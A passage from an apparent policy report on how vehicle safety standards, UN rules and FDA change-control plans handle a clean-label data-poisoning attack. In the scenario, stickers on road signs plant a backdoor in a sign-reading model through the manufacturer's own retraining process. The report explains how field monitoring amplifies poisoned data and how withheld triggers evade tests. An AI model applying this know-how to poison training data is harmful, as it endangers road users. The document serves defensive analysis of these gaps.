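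Monitoring the cars would not replace such reports. According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitors that run during operation typically report only whether the system has broken a safety constraint, not how likely it is to fail. A car with a backdoor may break no constraint until it encounters the trigger, so months of monitoring without a violation would be weak evidence that the training data was sound.

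Nobody can reopen the safety case every time a self-adapting device updates itself, so the developer has to make the safety argument before release. The argument must cover how the device learns as well as its initial model. It must state how far the parameters may move, which data may move them and what happens at the limit. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* describes monitors that switch a system to a safe behaviour when it violates its specification, and interfaces that let people oversee changes. If the device reaches one of its limits, the developer should treat this as a request for modification and find out what data the device has been learning from.

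## Field monitoring under the vehicle safety standards

Carmakers already have a process for reassessing a car's safety after release, when it mishandles something unexpected on the road. The process comes from voluntary standards published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sit alongside binding UN rules. ISO charges for the full texts, but the scopes, definitions and lists of clauses are free, and they are enough to trace how an unexpected event on the road leads to a retrained model. The process suits events that nobody staged, such as a sign covered in snow. An attacker who can stage an unexpected event may be able to use the same process to get more poisoned data into the training store.

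### Harm without a breakdown

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, such as a software bug that makes a car depart from its intended behaviour. It assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. But a car can also cause an accident when every part works as designed, because the design isn't good enough. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from such insufficiencies. The insufficiency may be in the specification, as when engineers never planned for an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. The standard also covers the insufficiencies of AI algorithms.

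An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever led the system to misread the sign, and the insufficiency is its poor accuracy. Engineers call a triggering condition "potential" until they have established that it can contribute to dangerous behaviour. In the January crash, the triggering condition is the yellow square on the stop sign, and the insufficiency is the link the model has learned between squares and speed limits.

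Before release, engineers test the hazardous scenarios they know about and estimate the remaining risk from those they don't. They might require a set number of test hours without dangerous behaviour. Such testing tends to find common triggering conditions and miss rare ones. It offers little protection against a backdoor, because the attacker can withhold the trigger, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, until the tests are over.

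Testing can't find every hazardous scenario, so manufacturers also have to monitor their cars after release. ISO added a clause on this to the 2022 edition, covering what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve problems.

### From a field finding to a new model

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. ISO considered detailed requirements impossible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly, and concentrated instead on how a manufacturer can argue that its own system is safe. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that this shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools.

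The dataset has its own life cycle, with stages for requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties that engineers should check during this cycle, including completeness, correctness, integrity and traceability. They use "correctness" to mean that the data match the real-world thing they are supposed to show, and "integrity" to mean protection against corruption and processing errors. A sharp, undamaged photograph of a real sign with a sticker on it therefore has both properties.

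ISO's clauses on operation cover, in order, collecting field data, evaluating the risk, choosing countermeasures, and "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". Findings from the field also change what engineers require of the next model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists insufficiencies discovered in operation among the sources of AI safety requirements, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes continuous learning from real-world data in the life cycle.

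Suppose the attacker puts yellow squares only on speed-limit signs, as in the clean-label version of the attack. The squares sometimes stop the current model from reading those signs, so drivers have to brake. The manufacturer then follows the process correctly.

| Step | With the yellow squares | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Collect field data | Cars upload moments when drivers braked near a marked speed-limit sign | Nobody arranged the scene for the cameras |
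| Find the cause | Engineers identify the square as a triggering condition | It is an accident of the road |
| Evaluate the risk | They count sightings to estimate how common squares are | Sightings reflect how common squares are |
| Choose a countermeasure | They decide to retrain, and ask for more pictures of signs with squares | More examples will make the model safer |
| Gather and label data | Cars look out for squares, and annotators label the signs correctly | The squares they find are typical |
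| Retrain and revalidate | The new model reads marked speed-limit signs and passes its tests | The tests would reveal any new weakness |
| Approve and release | The team updates the safety argument and closes the issue | The new model has solved the problem |

The squares were on the signs and confused the model, and the cameras recorded them accurately. The attacker has therefore created a genuine triggering condition. The engineers are right to want it fixed, but they make a mistake when they generalise from it.

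An attacker can easily distort the risk evaluation. If the attacker marks 20 signs on busy roads in one town and 500 of the manufacturer's cars pass each sign every day, the fleet will report 300,000 sightings in a month. An engineer who counts sightings instead of separate signs will think that squares are a widespread problem.

Gathering more data is the most dangerous step. Every square on the road is on a speed-limit sign, so a search for more squares returns only speed-limit signs, and the new model trains on thousands of examples that pair a square with a speed limit. The safety process thus removes a roadside attacker's two main obstacles, which are getting recordings selected and getting enough of them. This is an inference from how the process works, not a documented attack.

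### What a stop-sign test would miss

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows what the tests might look like for almost exactly this product. Hawkins sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO committee behind the specification. Hawkins uses an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement that the model correctly detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames.

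A model with a backdoor could easily meet that requirement. If it recognises unmarked stop signs in 97% of frames and never recognises those marked with a square, it still scores at least 95% if no more than about 2% of the frames show a marked sign. In a test set without marked signs, it scores 97%. Average error rates suit weaknesses that appear at random, but an attacker chooses when a backdoor takes effect.

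According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires evidence that gives confidence that there is no "unintended functionality". A backdoor surely counts as that, so a manufacturer could cite this requirement as a reason to search its models for triggers. The use case concentrates on natural difficulties. Its verification team, separate from the developers, adds images that human drivers find hard, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

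The most promising defence in the example is its completeness rule. Hawkins lists six features of the environment that can vary: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. The dataset must contain every feasible combination of them. Stickers aren't on the list, but if the manufacturer added "unexplained markings" as a seventh feature and applied the rule to every type of sign, the data team would have to find or create correctly labelled stop signs with yellow squares. These would break the link between squares and speed limits, so an ordinary safety requirement would have defeated the attack. However, this works only for markings that somebody has noticed, and an attacker could choose a less conspicuous one.

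### Rare cases and suspicious ones

Safety engineers want unusual data. Hawkins notes that the samples most important for safety are often rare in naturally gathered data, and asks for equal numbers of every type of sign. The use case's team therefore discards some of its many speed-limit signs and merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) cites work on the value of datasets that include triggering conditions, and the selection software that Abbaspour and colleagues describe is designed to pick out outliers.

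A security team has good reason to distrust the same recordings, since a scene staged by an attacker is also an outlier, but most outliers are legitimate. Suppose a fleet sends in 100,000 unusual recordings, of which 200 are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of the malicious ones while wrongly rejecting 5% of the rest. The filter discards 180 malicious recordings and 4,990 legitimate ones, and lets 20 malicious recordings through.

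Rejecting the 4,990 honest recordings reduces safety. Some will show snow-covered signs or oddly dressed pedestrians, which the current model handles badly, and without these examples the next model will do no better. If the test data passes through the same filter, the tests won't reveal this weakness. A filter that rejects unusual data can therefore create the kind of insufficiency that ISO 21448 is meant to prevent, while accepting everything lets in all 200 hostile recordings.

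The conflict is less severe if the manufacturer acts on the finding that yellow squares confuse the car without training on the recordings that revealed it. ISO's measures for reducing SOTIF risks include modifying the system, restricting a function and handing control back to the driver. The manufacturer could also ask the town to remove the squares, and could photograph squares on its own signs at a test track, using every type of sign. Training on those photographs would teach the model to ignore squares without repeating the attacker's pattern. The manufacturer could quarantine the original recordings outside the training store until someone has found out where the squares came from.

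This is slow and expensive, and pictures from a test track may not resemble real streets closely enough. A manufacturer could do this for a few dozen findings a year, but would have to rely on automatic checks for the rest of the 100,000 recordings and accept some losses of both kinds.

### Hazard analysis and threat analysis

ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and use of the system with the intention of causing harm. A table in the standard assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, a joint standard from ISO and the engineering body SAE. The same table assigns the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including other road users and passive infrastructure, to ISO 21448. A sticker on a sign is an attack, but it is also part of the surroundings and doesn't break into any system, so safety and security engineers could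 each reasonably assign it to the other team.

A hazard analysis starts with something dangerous the car might do and works out how it could happen and how bad it would be, while a threat analysis starts with a person who wants to cause damage. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* defines risk as a combination of an attack's feasibility and impact. According to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), analysts rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, and they rate feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs.

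ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't bring the two together. ISO excludes hazard analysis from the document's scope and leaves it to engineers working on the whole vehicle. The document's table of related publications doesn't mention ISO/SAE 21434, but the table covers publications on AI safety, so the omission may not be significant.

### Is the training store part of the car?

Both kinds of analysis apply to an "item", the system that carries out a vehicle function. A hazard or threat outside the item is easy to overlook, so it matters whether the item includes the manufacturer's store of training data.

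Threat analysis under ISO/SAE (2021) probably doesn't extend to a data centre that stores vehicle recordings. The standard covers only electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles, including their components and interfaces. The car's upload link is an interface, but the data centre isn't part of a vehicle. NewTec, a German engineering company, also says the standard doesn't apply to external systems.

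The hazard side is less clear. ISO 21448 covers communication with a back office if it can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard. Recordings affect the car's decisions only months later, through a new model, so the standard covers the training store only on a generous reading. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the trained model in the car and, through its dataset life cycle, to the data used to train it. However, the specification excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle and gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. It therefore covers the labels in the training store, including wrong ones produced when a square fools the automatic labeller, but largely doesn't cover the labeller, where those errors arise.

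ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), also called ISO/TS 5083, is newer and fits the case of the yellow squares better. A note to its definition of cybersecurity says that this can include "malicious modifications to the driving environment". ISO also allows an automated driving system to have elements outside the vehicle, but it defines the system by its ability to drive, and a training store doesn't drive. An "incident" includes an anomaly that could cause future harm, so a report of squares on signs could count as one even if no car had misread them. Field monitoring, cybersecurity monitoring and change management at least have sections in the same chapter, the one on operation.

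ISO/TS 5083 applies only to cars that drive themselves under some conditions (SAE levels 3 and 4), and it exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it came out in April 2025. Most cars that collect training data today have only driver assistance, so the standard doesn't cover them.

On a strict reading, the training store is outside the item in both analyses, although the hazard analysis must address the consequences of the store's contents. A manufacturer can draw the item boundary more widely. It can also keep the boundary and record an assumption that nobody has deliberately influenced the training data, provided it names someone to check whether the assumption still holds.

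### One entry for both analyses

The table shows how the manufacturer could enter the yellow squares in both analyses.

| | Hazard analysis | Threat analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen | Hazard: the car may not stop at a junction, because it reads a stop sign with a square as a speed-limit sign | Threat scenario: someone marks speed-limit signs so that the next model links squares with speed limits, then marks a stop sign |
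| Damage | Death or serious injury of a cyclist | The same, plus the cost of a recall and the loss of the function while the manufacturer retrains the model |
| How likely | How often cars meet a marked stop sign, and how often the map or the driver corrects the mistake | How hard it is to get enough marked signs into the training data |
| Control | Marked stop signs in the training and test data; a check against the map | A hold on recordings with unexplained markings; a count of separate signs instead of sightings |
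| Owner | Safety engineer | Security engineer |

The head of the data team should own the combined entry.

The feasibility rating is open to argument. The attack is easier because stickers are cheap and the road is open day and night. But the stickers have to stay up for weeks, and the attacker has to guess how the manufacturer selects and labels its recordings, so an analyst might well rate the feasibility as low. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* describes a scheme in which a serious impact gives a risk level of 3 out of 5 if feasibility is low and 4 if it is medium. If the safety team automatically collects more examples of every new triggering condition, the attacker needs fewer stickers, and the feasibility rating should rise. The security team can't know this unless the safety team tells it how the monitoring process works.

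Information also has to pass in the other direction, from field monitoring to threat analysis. According to SAE Update (2021), engineers can carry out a threat analysis at any point in a product's life. The manufacturer could therefore repeat it whenever field monitoring finds a triggering condition that someone might have created on purpose, such as a yellow square, but not for a natural one such as low sun.

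A 2018 paper by Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Cui, listed in ISO 21448's bibliography, combines safety and security analysis using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats a system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex with an example of STPA, so some safety teams will already know it. In retraining, the manufacturer is the controller, each new model is a command, and the fleet's recordings are the feedback. An STPA team would routinely ask what happens if the feedback is misleading. It could therefore discover the danger of poisoning without considering attackers, though it would need security engineers to judge how feasible an attack is.

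Work on datasets is not yet that advanced. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend STPA and three other methods for finding hazards in driving data, but leave threat modelling for datasets to future research. This leaves a gap in their sample requirements. For example, a dataset full of staged scenes would meet the requirement that a dataset for training and validation contain at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated.

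Dividing the work is even harder if a supplier trains the model on recordings from the carmaker's fleet. The ISO/SAE standard requires the companies to agree on who is responsible for which cybersecurity tasks. Unless that agreement mentions field data, each may leave checking the data to the other.

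## UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity, software updates and automated driving

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a government authority must approve a new design of car, known as a vehicle type, before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority checks documents and tests a sample vehicle. Once it approves the type, the manufacturer can build any number of cars of that type. Many of the requirements come from UN Regulations, which the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopts under a 1958 treaty whose parties recognise one another's approvals. The United States isn't a party to that treaty, and its carmakers certify their own vehicles.

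Type approval works best for products that don't change, but cars now receive new software, including retrained models, long after an authority has tested them. WP.29 has responded with rules on cybersecurity (Regulation 155), software updates (Regulation 156) and automated driving (Regulation 185). Under these rules, authorities examine the manufacturer's organisation as well as its cars. An authority could therefore ask how a manufacturer keeps poisoned data, such as images with yellow squares, out of its training data, but neither Regulation 155 nor Regulation 156 specifically requires it to.

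### Cybersecurity: Regulation 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a manufacturer to have a cyber security management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities by which it finds and treats the risk of cyberattacks on its vehicles. An authority certifies the system for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the type against the risks it finds and test those protections.

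UNECE divides the life of a vehicle type into three phases. The development phase ends when an authority approves the type, the production phase lasts as long as the manufacturer builds it, and the post-production phase lasts until the last vehicle is off the road. If the cars that recorded the yellow squares were approved two years earlier, the September training run took place in the production phase. Avižienis and colleagues would call the same run development, because they count every modification as development. An engineer and a lawyer discussing the same crash could therefore mean different things by "development".

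The manufacturer gains little by arguing about which phase the poisoning belongs to, because its management system must cover all three. However, the authority looks more closely before approval, when it tests a sample vehicle, than it does afterwards. After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle type's cybersecurity performance or its documentation, and the authority decides whether to assess the type again. Retraining a sign-reading model does not change the car's electronics or external interfaces, so the manufacturer may well conclude that it does not need to notify the authority.

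The manufacturer must also continually monitor its vehicles, including those registered to customers, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. It must report the results to the authority at least once a year. These duties would give the fleet staff a legal reason to look for altered signs in March, if an altered sign counts as a cyber threat. That is debatable, because UNECE defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any component. The logs might also contain little evidence of an attack, since the cars worked properly.

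Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every risk assessment must consider. It doesn't mention training data or machine learning. These entries come closest:

| Threat in Annex 5 | Resemblance to poisoning | Difference | Remedy in Annex 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: loss or compromise of vehicle data on back-end servers | An insider or intruder could alter recordings in the training store | The examples are break-ins, staff abuse, losses and leaks, not accurate recordings of a staged scene | Security controls on the servers |
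| 4.2: one attacker imitates many vehicles | Imaginary cars could also send in false training data | The entry concerns messages that a vehicle receives | Secure storage of cryptographic keys |
| 6.1: accepting information from an untrusted source | A manufacturer does this when it trains on whatever its cars see | The entry concerns messages that a vehicle receives | The vehicle checks that messages are authentic and intact |
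| 12.3: manipulation of software before an update | The model is already corrupt when a sound update process delivers it | The entry suggests tampering with the software itself | Secure update procedures |
| 20.4: falsified driving data, such as speed or mileage | A car's owner could send false data for training | The entry doesn't consider what a model might learn from the data | Access control, and comparing data from different sources |
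| 27.1: hardware or software built to enable an attack | A supplier could deliver a model with a backdoor | The supplier may not know about the backdoor | Good development practice |
| 32.1: manipulation of the information a sensor collects | A sticker changes what a camera records | The example is a magnet held to a gearbox sensor, which requires access to the car | Preventing and detecting unauthorised access |

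Entry 12.3 closely describes the November release, in which the update process works but the software was corrupt before the process began. The entry's remedy is secure update procedures, which don't help much when the procedures are already sound. Entry 32.1 is the nearest to the act in March, but its remedy is to prevent "unauthorised access", and a manufacturer can't control access to a public road.

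Comparing data from different sources is the most useful remedy on the list. If the automatic labeller mistook a stop sign with a square on it for a speed-limit sign, a map could expose the error. In the clean-label version of the attack, the labels would match the map, so the manufacturer would have to compare the recordings with older ones of the same signs to discover that the squares were new.

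Regulation 155's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. However, the regulation's Annex 5 is clearer about back-end servers, because it lists threats to them and a separate set of remedies for areas outside the vehicle. A manufacturer would struggle to argue that the regulation is irrelevant to a server that stores its cars' recordings, even if ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't apply to that server.

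The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", so it must still consider poisoning despite the gap in Annex 5. But an authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer hasn't considered the risks related to the listed threats. An unlisted threat gets assessed only if somebody thinks of it, and an assessor who checks Annex 5 line by line will find nothing about what a model learns.

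### Software updates: Regulation 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a second certified system for managing software updates. Its definitions are broad enough to include a retrained model. Glama's *un-r156.json*, a machine-readable copy of the original version, defines software as the part of an electronic control system that "consists of digital data and instruction", and a model's parameters are digital data. It defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version.

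Manufacturers can link software to approvals with an RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of a UN Regulation. For example, an R171SWIN identifies the software relevant to a car's approval under Regulation 171, which covers driver-control assistance systems. Anyone with the right equipment can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions each number covers, with a hash or similar fingerprint of each version.

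Suppose the sign-reading model belongs to a system approved under Regulation 171. The November release would then go through five steps.

1. **Identify the software.** The manufacturer records the new version and its hash.
2. **Assess the effect on approvals.** Engineers decide whether the update affects an approved system, changes any parameter used in its approval, or adds or alters functions. They also consider whether the existing test results still cover the car.
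3. **Notify the authority if necessary.** The authority can accept that the existing approval still holds or ask for a further test report. If the change leads to an extended or new approval, the RXSWIN changes too.
4. **Document the update.** The manufacturer records its purpose, the systems it may affect and whether it sought approval, and confirms that the update has passed verification and validation.
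5. **Deliver it.** The manufacturer protects the package from tampering, tells the driver what it is for and installs it safely.

The manufacturer carries out the second step itself, and much depends on it. Its engineers could reason that the new model does the old one's job better, and release it without asking anyone. They could also reason that a neural network's test results apply only to the parameters tested, so every retrained model needs new results. The second reading seems sounder, since a small change in the training data can greatly alter how the model treats one kind of sign.

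Carmakers have publicly supported something close to the stricter reading. At a WP.29 working party in September 2022, the expert from OICA, their international association, backed the view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. The remark appears in the session report published with *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations. But even if the authority asked for a new test report in November, the model would pass unless the test included marked stop signs.

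### The package, the weights and the data

The rules are most detailed about the release package. The manufacturer must identify it, check that it suits each target vehicle and protect it from manipulation before and during the update.

The package includes the model's weights, so the same rules apply to them, but nobody has to check what the model has learned. If the weights already contained a backdoor when the manufacturer computed the hash, the hash would still match in every car.

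The original version of Regulation 156 doesn't mention the data used to produce a model's weights. The nearest requirement is that the manufacturer must have appropriate processes for verifying and validating "software functionality and code". An assessor could reasonably question whether a process that ignores the training data is appropriate for a learned model. The manufacturer could reply that it tests the model's behaviour thoroughly, and the text doesn't clearly settle the question.

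The documentation might even make the poisoned release look like an improvement. In the previous example, the manufacturer retrained because squares on speed-limit signs made drivers brake. The release's stated purpose would be something like "better recognition of marked speed-limit signs", which would be true and which the tests would confirm.

The regulation's recovery requirement wouldn't help either. A car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if a wireless update fails or is interrupted, but the November update installs without trouble. To remove it after the crash, the manufacturer would have to choose an older version, check that it was safe and send it as another update.

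### The 01 series of amendments

WP.29 has since revised Regulation 156. The 01 series of amendments became binding on June 4, 2026 for the countries that apply the regulation, after none of them objected within six months, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l’ONU n° 156* (2026). UNECE's proposal for the amendments, *UN R156* (2025), concerns how manufacturers implement software identification numbers.

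Tightening these rules made sense because, under the original version, the RXSWIN changes only if an update leads to an extended or new approval. If the manufacturer decided that the November release didn't affect any approval, cars with the poisoned model would show the same RXSWIN as cars with the old one. Investigators would need the software versions in the manufacturer's register to tell them apart.

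The new series should make the numbers more common. Under one interpretation of UNECE's *UN R156* put to the responsible task force, a manufacturer that updates registered vehicles must assign a number for every approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no updates for that system. A related proposal would add the numbers to UNECE's regulations on steering, emergency braking, lane keeping and other functions. The manufacturer's management system may have to change, so its certificate will state which series the system meets.

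After a crash, better numbering would help an authority find the other cars with the same software, but not the recordings used to train the model, because an RXSWIN describes only the software. A manufacturer could keep its own record linking each software version to a list of its training data.

### Whether cars should learn on the road

Regulation 156 fits online learning badly. A model that adjusts its own parameters while the car is driving doesn't receive an update package, so it is doubtful whether the change counts as a software update. The parameters would also stop matching the recorded hash, so the manufacturer could no longer confirm that the car had the version it assessed.

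*Will AI Controlled Automated Vehicles Be Safe for Road Users?* (2023), a presentation by FIA Region I, the motoring federation's regional body for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, includes the line "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed". The federation also wants any AI learning "that derives from the driver" to be resettable, so it seems to accept some personalisation. A reset would also undo any poisoning, if it restored the original parameters and the owner knew to use it.

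At the 2022 meeting, the expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, similarly said that AI software would need to be frozen, so that its parameters no longer change, and tested before deployment. OICA agreed with the federation about online learning. The US expert questioned whether AI needed regulation at all.

The working party returned to the subject in May 2023, when OICA and CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, presented their *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). OICA's expert argued that the existing regulations still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it. France welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it, and Japan raised possible concerns about what happens after deployment. The ITU expert advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products.

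Immediately afterwards, according to the session report, OICA's expert named "poisoned data" as a major issue to address. The UK later suggested that draft guidelines based on the industry paper should address training data. A ban on online learning would not solve the problem raised in these remarks, because poisoned recordings can still reach a model that learns only at the manufacturer's premises.

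The discussions led to UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, which WP.29 adopted in June 2024. It recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment, and that AI software updates not "significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes. UNECE's published summary lists no recommendation on training data. The text began as a draft resolution, but the working party renamed it a guidance document to reflect how mature it was at the time. In March 2024, Canada and the European Commission valued the document but saw no need to endorse it at that stage, because it would change with the technology.

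The word "significantly" is hard to apply here. An engineer can judge whether a planned change, such as teaching a car to read a new kind of sign, is significant. A backdoor is a significant change that the engineer doesn't know about, and it would barely affect average accuracy.

### The automated-driving rules of June 2026

WP.29 adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. They consist of UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 treaty and its approval system, and Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 treaty decides whether to adopt all or part of such a regulation through its own legal process.

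The two instruments rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than earlier vehicle rules did. At a WP.29 session reported in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that auditors must examine the safety management system, which must cover the full life cycle. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

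Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case in the draft global regulation as how a manufacturer shows that it has identified and mitigated hazards. A safety case could suit poisoning much better than a fixed test, where an attacker can avoid detection by withholding the trigger. If the manufacturer retrains on fleet recordings, an authority could ask whether hostile recordings are among the hazards it identified and what evidence shows that it controls them.

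It is uncertain whether authorities will ask about training data. The published outline of the global regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), covers safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring, but doesn't mention training data. The draft regulation did contain a statement on the use of AI, and in CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025) the industry asked WP.29 to clarify it. WP.29 received a guidance document for both instruments in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027. Under one draft passage, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, authorities should check that the manufacturer's safety policy recognises risks throughout the life cycle of activities related to automated driving. Collecting and labelling fleet recordings is surely such an activity. But the guidance can only explain existing duties, since an earlier draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), stated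 that it wouldn't introduce new ones.

In-service monitoring would probably detect the attack late. The draft required manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The January crash would surely qualify, but a new sticker on a sign in March probably wouldn't. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented work on indicators that also count near misses and risky behaviour. These might pick up the hard braking near marked speed-limit signs, but they wouldn't reveal the backdoor in the November model before a car reached a marked stop sign.

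Some new driving systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera images to decisions. Japan warned in an October 2026 paper that it can be difficult to reproduce such a model's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. Investigators can show a separate sign reader a marked stop sign and see its wrong answer, but with a single model they would see only that the car didn't stop. Japan proposes to identify the issues first and consider amendments afterwards.

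Regulation 185 also does not apply to many of the cars that collect training data, because it covers only automated driving systems. A car whose driver remains in charge falls under other regulations, such as Regulation 171, even if its recordings help to train a driverless model.

### The working group on AI

WP.29 now has an informal working group on AI, which has drafted a reference document on AI in regulated safety systems. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence in Regulated Automotive* identifies risks at each stage of the life cycle, including data management, training, and monitoring in use. It lists poor documentation and traceability among the risks to the whole system. It also gives examples of how to manage these risks, drawing on ISO standards and on Regulations 155 and 156. The draft therefore addresses training data more directly than either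 regulation does, but as a reference document it doesn't bind manufacturers.

A text summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, apparently from the same group, treats the debate about online learning as settled. It states that regulated safety systems don't learn through incremental training in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before releasing it under Regulation 156. This describes an accepted practice, which is weaker than a ban, and a manufacturer could argue that the description doesn't cover a comfort feature or a parking aid.

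The Netherlands has made the proposal that would do most to address field data. In October 2026, it suggested that manufacturers have an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would cover the data life cycle, model development, change control and monitoring, and authorities would not need to re-approve model updates.

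Replacing re-approval with audits of the data life cycle might be a good exchange for poisoning, because re-testing a model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, while an audit could reveal that nobody checks recordings before training. The exchange is only worthwhile if the audit examines how field data enters the training store and the authority can still stop a particular release when something looks wrong. An auditor who visits every three years would see very little of the data that a fleet sends between visits.

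### What freezing a model prevents

Freezing a model prevents an attacker from changing it in a car that is already on the road. Someone who controls what a single car's sensors detect, such as a neighbour with a projector outside its usual parking space, can't gradually train its model to ignore stop signs. All cars with the same version have the same parameters, so the manufacturer can reproduce a fault from one car on a test bench. Freezing also denies an attacker the quick feedback that online learning gives.

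Freezing does not repair a model that was poisoned before the freeze. The September training run taught the model to misread marked stop signs, and freezing preserves that mistake in every car until the next update. Further training on clean recordings might have gradually removed the backdoor, but a frozen model gets no further training, so the attacker can trigger the backdoor by putting a square on a stop sign at any time before the manufacturer replaces the model.

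A series of frozen models can also drift much as an online learner does. Suppose poisoned recordings lower the recognition rate for marked stop signs by 5 percentage points with each release. After four releases, the rate has fallen from 95% to 75%, although no single release looks much worse than the one before. Regulation 156 partly addresses this by requiring the manufacturer to consider whether an update alters the vehicle's functionality compared with when it was registered, not just since the last update. Testing each new model against the version in the car at registration would reveal the full 20-point fall, if the test included marked stop signs.

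Freezing is still worth requiring, because it guarantees time between data intake and release. In the road-sign example, the manufacturer had five months, from April to September, to delete the recordings before any model was trained on them. The UN rules give the manufacturer that time but don't yet clearly require it to check the data during those months.

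## Changes approved in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can ask the regulator to approve changes it hasn't made yet. The manufacturer submits a plan describing what it intends to change, how it will test each new version and what results the version must achieve. If the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can release any version that meets the plan's terms without a new application. The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. Under the UN rules on software updates, by contrast, a carmaker works out after each retraining whether it has to consult the authority.

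Medical devices need an arrangement like this because a model that never changes may become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients and change their methods. But the regulator approves the plan before anyone has collected the data for later versions of the model. If someone then corrupts that data, the resulting model may still meet every term of the plan.

### The American plan

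The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a predetermined change control plan. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, explains that plans are optional, so a manufacturer can still apply separately for each significant change.

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan cover the changes themselves, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. FDA explained these three parts at length in the December 2024 version.

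The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. FDA wanted only a limited number of changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. Retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy, or adding support for another make of scanner, may qualify. In one of the agency's invented examples, a program checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the program to find more misplaced tubes, but it has to apply again if it uses the same X-rays to teach the program to recognise collapsed lungs.

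The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will carry out each change, including data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It must state the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. A manufacturer that retrains on hospital records could list poisoning in this assessment as a risk of every retraining.

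The guidance isn't binding, but FDA expects a manufacturer with an authorised plan to follow that plan. In another of FDA's examples, the maker of a program that recommends ventilator settings can't label its new data in the way the protocol describes, so it uses a different method. The maker needs to submit a new application, even though the plan included the change itself. FDA generally regards a device that departs from its plan as "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the agency to seize the product or seek an injunction.

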